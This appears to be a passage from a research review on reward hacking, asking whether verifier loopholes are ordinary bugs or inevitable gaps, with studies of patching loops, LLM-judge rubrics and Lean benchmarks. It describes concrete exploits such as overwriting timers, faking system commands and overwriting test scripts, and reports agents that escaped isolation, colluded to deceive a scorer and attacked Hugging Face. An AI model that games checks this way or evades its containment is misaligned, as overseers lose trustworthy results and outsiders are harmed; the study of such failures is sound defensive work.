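These proofs don't depend on how the scorer works, so it could be a test suite or an LLM judge that answers yes or no. This is the best formal support for treating the two as one failure, although the proofs don't cover the graded scores of a typical reward model. They also apply after a successful patch, because developers then have a new scorer and a new training record. Even if that record has no visible problems, it can't show that the patch was the last one needed.

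The proofs are this general because they assume no knowledge of the task, so any labeling of the accepted answers that fits the verdicts counts as possible. Developers can usually rule out many of these labelings. They know, for instance, that an infinite speedup on a GPU kernel must be an error. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can exclude the labelings that their proofs rely on. The scorers differ here, because developers can check a test suite against the requirements but can't do the same with the weights of a reward model. The theorem treats programs and networks alike partly because it leaves out this advantage, which the first view claims for programs.

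Audits supply the missing information by checking whether an accepted answer is correct, which rules out every imaginary world with the opposite label. Moya and colleagues use the results to adjust each training update so that audited errors become less likely. They remove any part of the adjustment that would change how fast acceptance grows, so probability taken from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

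They tested this on a small language model that had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The scorer checked only the last two digits, and each question included a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest, so copying the hint earned full reward. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the scorer accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. When they left the scorer unpatched but audited every accepted answer during training, 97.2% of the test answers were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers still gave 95.2%.

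This success doesn't transfer easily to a large training run. The experiment had one common exploit, which random audits were sure to catch, but audits could miss a new and rare one for a long time. A large run would also need too many audits. If a scorer accepted half of 100 million attempts, roughly the scale of Reflection AI's run, auditing a quarter of the accepted ones would take 12.5 million checks. People can't do that many, and an LLM judge would be another imperfect scorer.

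### Longer tasks and stronger search

The argument so far has concerned a fixed task and a fixed scorer. A further argument is that possible exploits multiply faster than people can remove them. An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each step can take 100,000 different paths through a 5-step task and $10^{50}$ through a 50-step task. More computing power lets training explore more of these paths, while the number of people who write patches grows slowly. The policy also gets feedback from the scorer on every attempt, but developers learn about their true objective only when someone examines a doubtful case and decides whether it counts as cheating.

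Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a formal version. They describe the quality of a piece of work by $N$ separate dimensions, of which the evaluation covers only $K$. An agent with limited effort will then neglect the dimensions that nobody measures, whatever kind of scorer does the measuring. They call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". The number of dimensions grows with the number of tools $T$, since tools can also go wrong in combination:

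$$N(T) \ge T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of tool pairs that interact. Suppose it is 0.1, the formula holds with equality, and developers can check only one dimension per tool. With 10 tools, they cover 10 of 14.5 dimensions, or 69%. With 100 tools, they cover 100 of 595, or 17%.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that each dimension needs its own check, which takes separate effort. But some patches, such as file permissions that protect expected outputs, cover many combinations of tools at once. Most of the $10^{50}$ paths through a long task are not distinct exploits, and those that involve cheating may share a few causes.

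Wang and Huang give a weaker reply to another objection, that a single evaluator might judge the whole task at once. They answer that one score can cover only one dimension. But in their own model, the true objective is also a single number, a weighted sum of all the qualities. An agent rewarded with exactly that number would neglect none of them, because every quality affects the score.

A search for exploits can spread well beyond the test itself, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software through a given weakness. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, some tasks were impossible because the weakness did not allow a break-in. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to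 exchange messages, and many worked together to deceive the scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents had a general way to produce the required answers within hours. They did not rely on it because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check. That belief alone led the agents to pursue other targets, including the logs of their own actions and the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Someone listing loopholes in the ExploitGym scorer would probably not have included those servers.

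The incident is weaker evidence that patching can't keep up. It happened during an evaluation, so these runs don't show what training would have reinforced. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, does mention that, according to an OpenAI presentation, agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. But two conditions behind the incident were ordinary faults that developers can correct: the impossible tasks and a shared software store that let the agents notice one another.

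Impossible tasks are especially harmful in training because every honest attempt receives a reward of 0, so only an exploit can earn more. If 1 of 16 attempts finds one, its $A_i$ in DeepSeek's formula is about 3.9, more than twice the 1.73 that each successful attempt receives when 4 of the 16 succeed. Removing such tasks reduces the reward for cheating without closing any loopholes. Developers can also use AI to search for exploits and write patches, as Zhong and colleagues did for KernelBench, so stronger models help the defense too. Even if patching must fail against unlimited search, the amount of search needed to defeat it may be far more than any training run that developers carry out will do.

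### Rice's theorem and strict checkers

*The Verification Horizon* also cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result from computability theory. The theorem covers properties of what a program does, such as sorting every list correctly, rather than how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

The proof uses a program that first runs an arbitrary program $P$ and then sorts its input correctly. This new program is a correct sorter only if $P$ eventually finishes. A procedure that could recognize every correct sorter could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

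Rice's theorem applies to an LLM judge as much as to a test suite, so neither can grade every program correctly. But the theorem permits a grader without exploits, one that never accepts a wrong program but sometimes rejects a correct one. Such a grader could require each program to come with a formal proof of correctness, which a proof checker such as Lean can verify step by step. It would reject the strange sorter above unless someone also proved that $P$ finishes. The policy loses little, since it can submit a sorter without $P$. Wang and Huang also note that their result doesn't apply if an evaluation covers every dimension, which they consider technically possible in formal verification but unrealistic for general AI.

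Most useful software has no formal proof, so a grader that requires one would reject nearly everything and give the policy little to learn from. But for tasks where proofs are practical, a program can reject every answer it can't confirm, and no known training method guarantees that a neural network will do the same.

A proof shows only that a program meets its written specification. If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is valid. Improving the proof checker would not help. Someone has to add the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input.

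## The view that the line runs between faulty checks and missing requirements

A third position holds that the difference between a faulty check and a missing requirement matters more than whether the scorer is a program or a neural network. A faulty check tests a requirement badly. The overwritten timer in KernelBench is an example, because the developers did require speed but measured it badly. A requirement is missing when the developers want something that the scorer doesn't test at all, and the sorting function that always returns an empty list exploits this kind of omission. Both problems occur in programs and in learned scorers.

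| | Faulty check | Missing requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Program | A timer that the submission can overwrite | A sorting specification that doesn't require the output to keep the input's items |
| Learned scorer | A judge that accepts a blank space as the answer to a mathematics problem | A grading rubric with no penalty for padding or false claims |

No single paper argues for this position in full. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) separate errors in checking from errors in the stated problem for benchmarks of proof-writing models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar separation for LLM judges, and Ray identifies "verifier implementation defects" as one class of loophole. Combining these into one distinction that covers both programs and networks goes further than any of the three sources.

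If this view is right, the first two views each describe part of the problem. Developers can find a faulty check by comparing the scorer's verdicts with the requirement it is supposed to test, and if the scorer is a program, they can usually fix it. When a requirement is missing, they have nothing to compare the verdicts with, and switching between a program and a network doesn't supply the requirement.

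### A nearly faultless checker and an unreliable statement

Proof assistants such as Lean separate the two kinds of error unusually well. The policy receives a formal statement and has to supply a proof, and a program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement. Epoch AI requires Lean proofs in a benchmark of open mathematical conjectures because programs that check answers directly sometimes accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. But, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues stress, the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the problem people had in mind.

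Lean's checking step has had faults. In versions before 4.20.0, a command named `apply?` could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked in the normal way. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows another bug, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1 and made a bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked in that version.

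Lean's developers have fixed both bugs, as we would expect on the first view. Other shortcuts have equally direct remedies. A policy that can edit the proof file may weaken the statement it has to prove, or add that statement as an axiom, which needs no proof. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) blocks both by freezing the statement and running Lean Comparator, a tool that rejects files with gaps in the proof or axioms outside an approved list.

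The statements themselves are much less reliable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 findings. Some are false alarms, but 398 came with mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample to the statement. In one combinatorics problem, the hypotheses contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a trivial proof passed. Another problem asked for an inequality and for the cases where its two sides are equal, but the Lean statement contained only the inequality.

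Of these two examples, only the dropped question about equality is a missing requirement. The contradiction arose because someone wrongly encoded a condition that the problem does contain. Lean's arithmetic can cause similar errors. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and a formula copied exactly from a textbook can mean something different in Lean. These are faulty checks, even though they occur in the statement and not in the kernel. Developers repair them by correcting the existing encoding, whereas they repair an omission by adding what was left out.

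Sometimes a requirement is already missing before a problem is formalized. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 from Paul Erdős's collection. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem would first have to confirm the formal statement. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Terence Tao explained that Erdős himself had left out a key hypothesis. Without it, the problem follows from a known result. Aristotle's proof is correct, but it solves an easier problem than the one Erdős intended.

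Language models now write many formal statements, so the kernel often checks the output of a learned component. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates steps from students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices with incompatible dimensions. Lean could not compile the step as written, so the translator corrected the error, and Lean checked a step that the student had not taken. This is a faulty check, and it mainly affects the answers that are most important to reject.

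*(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) reports that a single unfaithful definition among many often undermined the meaning of every theorem a project aimed to prove. Its remedy is to settle the statements and definitions before any proving starts, offer them for human review, and reopen the review if anything changes. Even with a nearly faultless checker, the reward depends on someone knowing what the theorem should mean.

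### Lists of labels in place of a rule

Missing requirements also occur in ordinary verifiers, and a policy can exploit them without tampering with anything. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a logical rule that explains why some go east and others west. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The verifier applied the rule to the trains in the task and checked whether it gave the right directions. An answer that merely states "train 0 goes east" also passes this check, because it does not test whether the rule is a general pattern, as the prompt required.

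To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues ran every answer through a second check, in which the trains and cars had new names but the same colors and other attributes. A genuine rule about red cars still works because the cars' colors haven't changed, but a list of trains fails because its names no longer refer to anything. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one.

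Each model answered 1,000 tasks once, with 250 tasks at each of four levels of difficulty.

| Model | Hard tasks solved with a genuine rule | Shortcuts on the 250 hard tasks | Shortcuts on all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
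| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

Some shortcuts were plain lists. Others were lists written as rules, for example that a train goes east if it has one particular car, or another particular car, and so on through all the eastbound trains. These look like general rules at first glance.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning against verifiers, since none of the models without such training took any. But two OLMo-3 models with this training also took none, while OLMo-3.1, which had more of it, took 13. The researchers could only presume how OpenAI had trained the GPT models.

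Their controlled experiment is better evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one against the original verifier and one against the renamed version. With the original verifier, the scores from the two checks rose together until about step 250 and then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the renamed version, the gap stayed near zero.

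The renaming check blocks every answer that depends on names, and a developer can see why without listing those answers. But it doesn't fully capture the requirement. A policy could describe each eastbound train in full, car by car, and join the descriptions with "or". If no westbound train fits any of the descriptions, both checks would accept that answer even though it contains no general pattern, so comparing their results wouldn't reveal it. Blocking it would take a further requirement, such as a limit on the rule's length or a test on new trains.

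### Two deletions that leave the same result

Sometimes developers know exactly which check a verifier is missing and still can't add it. Zhong and colleagues describe a Terminal Bench task that requires the agent to destroy data with `shred`, a command that overwrites a file several times to prevent recovery. The ordinary deletion command, `rm -rf`, removes the file from its directory without overwriting the contents. The verifier runs inside a container with no access to the underlying storage, so it can't distinguish the results of the two commands.

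If the verifier's only evidence is that state $s$, its reward is some function $V(s)$. A patch can change $V$, but it can't make $V$ give two different rewards for the same $s$, so the verifier must accept both deletions or reject both. An LLM judge that examines the same state has this limitation too.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks require redesigning the evaluation infrastructure. With access to the storage device, the verifier could inspect the overwritten data. A log of the agent's commands would also help, and either a program or an LLM judge could read it. But the log would be misleading if the agent replaced `shred` with a script that printed the expected output, as an agent did with another system command on a different task in the same study.

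### Better judges and incomplete rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives the clearest evidence that the two kinds of error need different remedies in learned scorers. An LLM judge graded answers to medical and scientific questions against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. To find faulty checks, the researchers kept the rubric fixed and compared the judge with a panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. To find missing requirements, they compared the panel's preferences with and without the rubric.

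The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both fields. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

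The judges' mistakes followed three patterns. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer never stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a loosely related claim as the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. This regularity suggests that a neural scorer's errors have something in common. But developers can't work out what to change in the network just by naming a pattern.

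The strong judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. In the medical run with that judge, the panel preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of questions when it applied the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

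The structure of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, answers grew longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. The policy satisfied more of the criteria for inclusion (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others.

Better judging reduced the decline in overall quality. The overall quality of medical answers fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. One reading is that faulty checks caused most of the difference between the two judges, and incomplete rubrics caused most of the decline that remained with the strong judge. That division is rough, because the strong judge still made mistakes. Language models also rated the overall quality, and they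 may rate long answers lower than a patient or a scientist would.

### Which errors a policy exploits

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* allows a more direct comparison, because it starts with an exact scorer and damages one part at a time. The policy has to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain, and there are 124,416 possible requests. The researchers can therefore compute exactly which features are enough to determine each decision. The main part of the exact reward combines precision $P$, the share of cited features that matter, with recall $R$, the share of a sufficient set of features that the explanation cites:

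$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose three features determine a decision. An explanation that cites only those three features scores 1. If it cites those three and five others, then $P = 3/8$, $R = 1$ and the score falls to 0.55.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact scorer and damaged versions of it. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start. Where the table below gives two scores, they come from two runs. The middle column applies the distinction between faulty checks and missing requirements, which the study does not use.

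| Scorer used in training | Type of error | True score at the end | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scorer | None | 0.838, 0.905 | Improvement |
| Tests only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision | Missing requirement | 0.667, 0.639 | Exploited by citing extra features |
| Measures recall but not precision | Missing requirement | 0.692 | Exploited by citing extra features |
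| Tests the stated decision but not the reasons | Missing requirement | 0.714 | Almost nothing to learn from |
| Misreads each feature with a probability of 15% | Faulty check | 0.678, 0.648 | Weakened learning |
| Uses an outdated copy of the access rules | Faulty check | 0.875, 0.840 | No clear harm |
| Confuses some related features | Faulty check | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Uses an LLM to identify the cited features | Faulty check | 0.865 | No clear harm |

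Both scorers that the policy exploited omitted a requirement to cite nothing irrelevant. When the scorer tested only whether the features were sufficient, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, and the training reward was nearly perfect. None of the faulty checks had this effect. Whether the scorer was a program or a network didn't predict the outcome. The policy exploited two programs but not the LLM judge, although the researchers trained against that judge only once.

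However, omitting a requirement did not always lead to exploitation. The scorer that ignored reasons omitted the most, but the policy already stated the right decision almost every time, so on 137 of the 150 steps, all its answers to a question received the same reward and it learned nothing. Random misreading was a faulty check, and it lowered the true score about as much as the exploits did.

According to the study's own explanation, a policy exploits a scorer when the scorer overrates bad answers enough to rank them above better ones and the policy can learn to produce those answers. A missing requirement often causes this overrating, because a scorer that doesn't penalize irrelevant features overrates every answer that contains them. A faulty check, such as the KernelBench timer, can cause it too. The distinction between faulty checks and missing requirements is therefore a poor guide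 to which errors a policy will exploit, though it is more useful for deciding what a repair has to supply.

The padding result held up, but the effect was smaller. In 10 further runs with different models and software, training with the sufficiency scorer always gave a lower true score than exact training, and the difference was clear in seven. The gap was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment.

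### Two other classifications

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (Millidge, 2026) classifies exploits by how widely the learned behavior applies. A "high complexity" hack is a peculiar sequence of moves closely fitted to one reward function, like those that early agents found in Atari games. A "low complexity" hack is a general strategy that works on many tasks, such as looking outside the test environment for the answers. Millidge places current frontier models in the low complexity group, citing the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

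This classification concerns the policy, so it applies whether the scorer is code or a network. It is also independent of the distinction between faulty checks and missing requirements. A policy that overwrites a timer exploits a faulty check whether it has learned one specific line of code or a general habit of searching for something to overwrite. The timer needs the same repair in both cases, but that repair may be enough to stop the first policy, while the second will probably search for another exploit.

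Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical measure tends to stop working once people use it for control, provides another classification. Manheim and Garrabrant divided it into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarize:

- **Regressional:** the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A basketball team that selects players by height alone will miss some better, shorter ones.
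- **Extremal:** optimization leads outside the range in which the correlation held.
- **Causal:** the proxy and the goal tend to occur together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal.
- **Adversarial:** someone deliberately games the proxy.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) applied this scheme to a dataset of 3,632 exploits in 331 command-line environments from *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026). The largest category they discuss, with 2,243 attempts, is hollow implementations, which pass the verifier without doing the work. They call these extremal. They classify reading the verifier's source code to extract the expected outputs as adversarial, and following the letter of a constraint while violating its intent as causal.

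The same mechanisms can affect learned scorers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that learns to favor long answers because informative answers tend to be long. A policy can then earn more reward by adding words without adding information, which is a causal failure. The paper describes adversarial failures as unlikely in its experiments because its models were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

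A Goodhart label often doesn't show what needs to be fixed. A hollow implementation may pass because a check is faulty (a test can't distinguish a fake program from a real one) or because a requirement is missing (nobody wrote a test for the function). Both cases would be labelled extremal. Belenky and colleagues also assigned their labels to whole categories of exploits, by argument. They suggest that future work label each exploit separately, along with the defect that allowed it, and ask what the task had left unspecified.

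### How developers learn that something is missing

One objection is that developers can add missing requirements one at a time, just as they fix bugs. Helff and colleagues added a check with new names. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* recommends adding precision to rewards that measure only sufficiency or recall, and rubric writers can add penalties for false claims. Once written down, a requirement becomes an ordinary check, so the distinction seems to matter only until someone notices the omission.

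But noticing a missing requirement is often the hard part. A faulty check conflicts with a requirement that already exists, so developers can look for the conflict. Ray did this by comparing loose verifiers with strict ones, and the rubric study did it by giving the same rubric to better judges. These comparisons can't reveal an omission that both sides share. In the medical run with the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's reward under the rubric rose together. The decline in quality appeared only when the panel judged the answers without the rubric.

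Some evidence that a scorer is missing a requirement has to come from outside its written requirements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues can detect contradictory hypotheses automatically, but they still need people to confirm whether a formal statement matches the original problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* suggests why people will keep finding omissions: a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but it is much harder to list every way an answer might mislead.

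Millidge considers this lack of information the main obstacle. Sometimes the information doesn't exist yet, because nobody has decided whether a particular shortcut is acceptable. Developers can strengthen a learned scorer by training it against the policy, but they still have to specify which unclear cases count as exploits.

One of Millidge's proposals is to let the policy appeal against a faulty task. It would have to submit evidence, such as proof that a necessary file is missing, and estimate the probability that the appeal will succeed. A separate scorer would check the evidence and pass difficult cases to more capable scorers and eventually to a person. The policy's reward for the appeal would depend on how accurate its estimate was, so that exaggerating wouldn't increase the reward. Appeals could help developers find impossible tasks. They seem less suited to finding missing requirements,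 because a policy that gets more reward from an omission has little incentive to report it.

Some omissions are easy to notice. Millidge points out that an LLM judge could easily have recognized the attack on Hugging Face as wrong, but the system did not pass this information to the scorer. Developers can add such a requirement as soon as they think of it. The deletion task is harder, even though its requirement is clear, because the verifier lacks the evidence to test whether it was met.

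The boundary between the two kinds of error also depends on how developers describe what they want. If a test suite omits negative numbers, they can call this a faulty check of the requirement that the function work on every input, or a missing requirement about negative numbers. Under either description, someone has to think of testing negative numbers unless the developers have a trusted program that handles them correctly. If they do, they can run it and the function on random inputs and find disagreements automatically.

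## Does repeated patching of a verifier run out of exploits?

In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues tested whether exploits run out by having language models attack and repair verifiers in turn. Exploits should run out after enough rounds if verifier loopholes are ordinary bugs, but new ones should keep turning up if every proxy has gaps that patches can't close.

They first measured how common exploits were. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and told the models to pass the verifier without doing the work. The models could not read the verifier's code. The verifiers passed 4,848 attempts, and an LLM judge classified three quarters of these as exploits. At least one exploit worked on 323 tasks, or 16%. The researchers checked 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false alarms. Zeng and colleagues, who include several of the same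 researchers, later counted 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860 from the same number of exploits, which would be 22%.

Many of these tasks had several unrelated exploits. One task asked the agent to set up a virtual display on a server so that it could take screenshots at three resolutions. Some agents built empty software packages with the right names. Others started a dummy process that looked like the display program, and others replaced the command that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines. Patching one of these exploits leaves the other two open, so a single round of repairs is rarely enough.

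### The hacker, the fixer and the solver

Zhong and colleagues automated the repairs with three agents. In each round, a hacker makes up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer reads a record of the attack and edits the verifier to block it. A solver then attempts the task honestly against the new version. If the solver fails, the loop discards the patch, and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds.

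The hacker and fixer find more when the hacker can read the verifier's code and fixers working on different tasks share a pool of general repairs. The hacker and fixer both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model. The researchers then tested the patched verifiers with held-out attacks from stronger models that could not see the code.

### KernelBench: the old attacks fail, but new ones keep coming

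The loop ran on KernelBench's 100 first-level tasks, which share one harness. The table shows how often the harness accepted Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks and honest attempts. For the "relaxed" versions, the researchers removed two over-strict checks after the run.

| Version of the harness | Attacks using published strategies | Attacks without hints | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
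| Round 2, relaxed | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Round 5, as the loop left it | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 8, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Round 8, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 11, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Final, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Final, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At round 5, the loop's own version of the verifier stopped nearly every attack, but it also rejected every honest kernel. When the researchers removed the two over-strict checks, 61% of the attacks without hints worked again, so much of the protection had come from checks that made the verifier useless. By round 8, the protection no longer depended on those checks, since the relaxed version accepted no attacks and 98% of the honest attempts.

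One of the two checks was the disabled Python module described earlier. The other ran each timed call in a new thread, which broke kernels that create their own connection to Nvidia's mathematics library. Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write such kernels and Gemini doesn't, so the unrelaxed version from round 11 accepted 94% of Gemini's honest attempts but only 22% of Opus's. Developers who test a patch with honest answers from a single model can miss that it rejects honest answers from other models.

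From round 8 on, the relaxed harness also stopped every attack from Opus 4.7, which had succeeded in 61% of its unhinted attempts on the original. But the hacker inside the loop was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds, some of which only imported shared repairs.

These results are compatible because the two kinds of attacker had different information. The hacker in the loop read the code and adapted to each patch. The held-out attacks came from models that saw neither the code nor the result of an attempt, and every version of the verifier was tested on the same stored attacks. Zhong and colleagues argue that reusing the attacks is fair, since an attacker without feedback would write the same submissions whatever the patches. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a policy in training gets a reward after every attempt and can adapt to a patched verifier, so the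 zeros in the table are weaker evidence about training.

An attacker can also stop finding exploits while some remain. In one comparison, the researchers ran the loop without access to the code or shared repairs. After two rounds, the hacker failed three times in a row, and the loop marked the harness as robust. When Opus 4.7 then attacked the harness without hints, it succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as before any patching.

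The repairs did not accumulate smoothly either. At round 11, a fixer importing repairs from the shared pool tested the result with an honest kernel, saw the kernel fail, and narrowed the check responsible. In the next two rounds, the loop imported the broad version of the check again from other tasks, undoing the improvement. A solver that wrote varied honest kernels would probably have caught the mistake each time. This is compatible with the view that loopholes are ordinary bugs, but only if developers test honest answers as carefully as attacks.

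### Terminal Bench: many verifiers instead of one

The same loop worked less well on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, where the solver was a language model instead of a fixed reference solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate when attacking without hints fell from 39% to 17%. The success rate of attacks based on eight published strategies fell only from 50% to 39%. The most successful strategy leaves a program running in the background that waits for the test script to appear, then overwrites the script. It worked in 87% of attempts before the patches and 73% after.

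The main difference between KernelBench and Terminal Bench is how much their tasks have in common. KernelBench tasks share a harness, so a repair found on one task could be used on others. The pool ended with 171 contributions from 45 tasks, and the harness for the matrix multiplication task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from that task itself. Each Terminal Bench task has its own tests, so the tasks there could share only repairs to the standard code around those tests.

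The verifiers also ran in the container where the agent had worked. All eight published strategies, such as replacing the Python interpreter, rely on the agent's access to that container. A fixer can add checks for such tampering, but the checks run in the same compromised container. Editing the verifier can't repair the deletion task that accepts `rm -rf` in place of `shred`.

Patching also lowered the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions that the verifiers accepted, from 76.1% to 65.2%. One task was to debug a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts one of two outcomes. Some attackers had faked the flag that reports a finished calculation, so the fixer added a test that compared intermediate values with a reference. The test stopped this exploit, but it also rejected honest solutions that changed the quantity being minimized, for instance to prevent overfitting, even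 though the task allowed such changes.

Some patches may even have created new ways to exploit the verifier. When the hacker couldn't read the code but fixers shared their repairs, the success rate of attacks using the published strategies rose from 43% to 51% after patching, excluding honest solutions. The researchers' explanation is that this hacker never tried to replace system programs, so the fixers left that weakness alone while adding more scripts that relied on those programs.

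### Patching after the design has improved

Zeng and colleagues addressed several of these problems in a later version of the loop. They isolated each verifier before patching began, and a patch had to pass a review, accept a stored set of honest solutions, and allow a new honest attempt to succeed. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, the figures for Opus 5 were:

| | Original | After isolation | After isolation and patching |
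|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks by a model that reads the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Patching harmed honest solutions much less than in the earlier study, so the 11-point loss there was avoidable. When the researchers collected up to 15 attacks on the isolated verifiers and repaired everything at once, Opus 5's attacks still succeeded in at least 72.5% of attempts when it could read the code. Attacking again after each repair lowered this to 63.1%. The rate fell at every checkpoint they measured, which suggests that the patches were accumulating, but the verifiers were still far from free of exploits.

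Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, found that the outcome of patching depends heavily on a benchmark's initial design. Their system, BenchJack, audits a benchmark's code and writes exploits that earn points without solving any tasks. It obtained nearly perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks. A coding agent then patched each benchmark, and almost all of the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions from scratch, its success rate fell by more than half on only four of them.

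Those four already had features such as strong isolation and structured output. After three rounds of patching, fewer than 10% of their tasks were exploitable, and BenchJack found no exploits in two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. In the other benchmarks, small code changes didn't stop the agent from interfering with the evaluation. Wang, Li and colleagues call such flaws "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". Developers can still correct them by separating the agent from the evaluator.

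More rounds of patching don't guarantee that the exploits run out. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in simulations of social rules, such as those for credit cards and drug patents, and added constraints as the models found loopholes. Over 100 iterations in five environments, the best scores leveled off early, but the number of loopholes found kept growing. Many constraints addressed the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism, so the models could comply with the new wording and keep using much the same exploit. The simulations used written rules rather than test suites, but a verifier patch that searches for one suspicious string has the same weakness.

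### Checking whether the repairs work

All these counts assume that a patch marked as successful blocks its exploit. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tested that assumption on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. An attacking model wrote code changes that passed a task's tests. Rajan then ran each change and the human programmers' fix on additional inputs, and counted the task as exploitable if the results differed.

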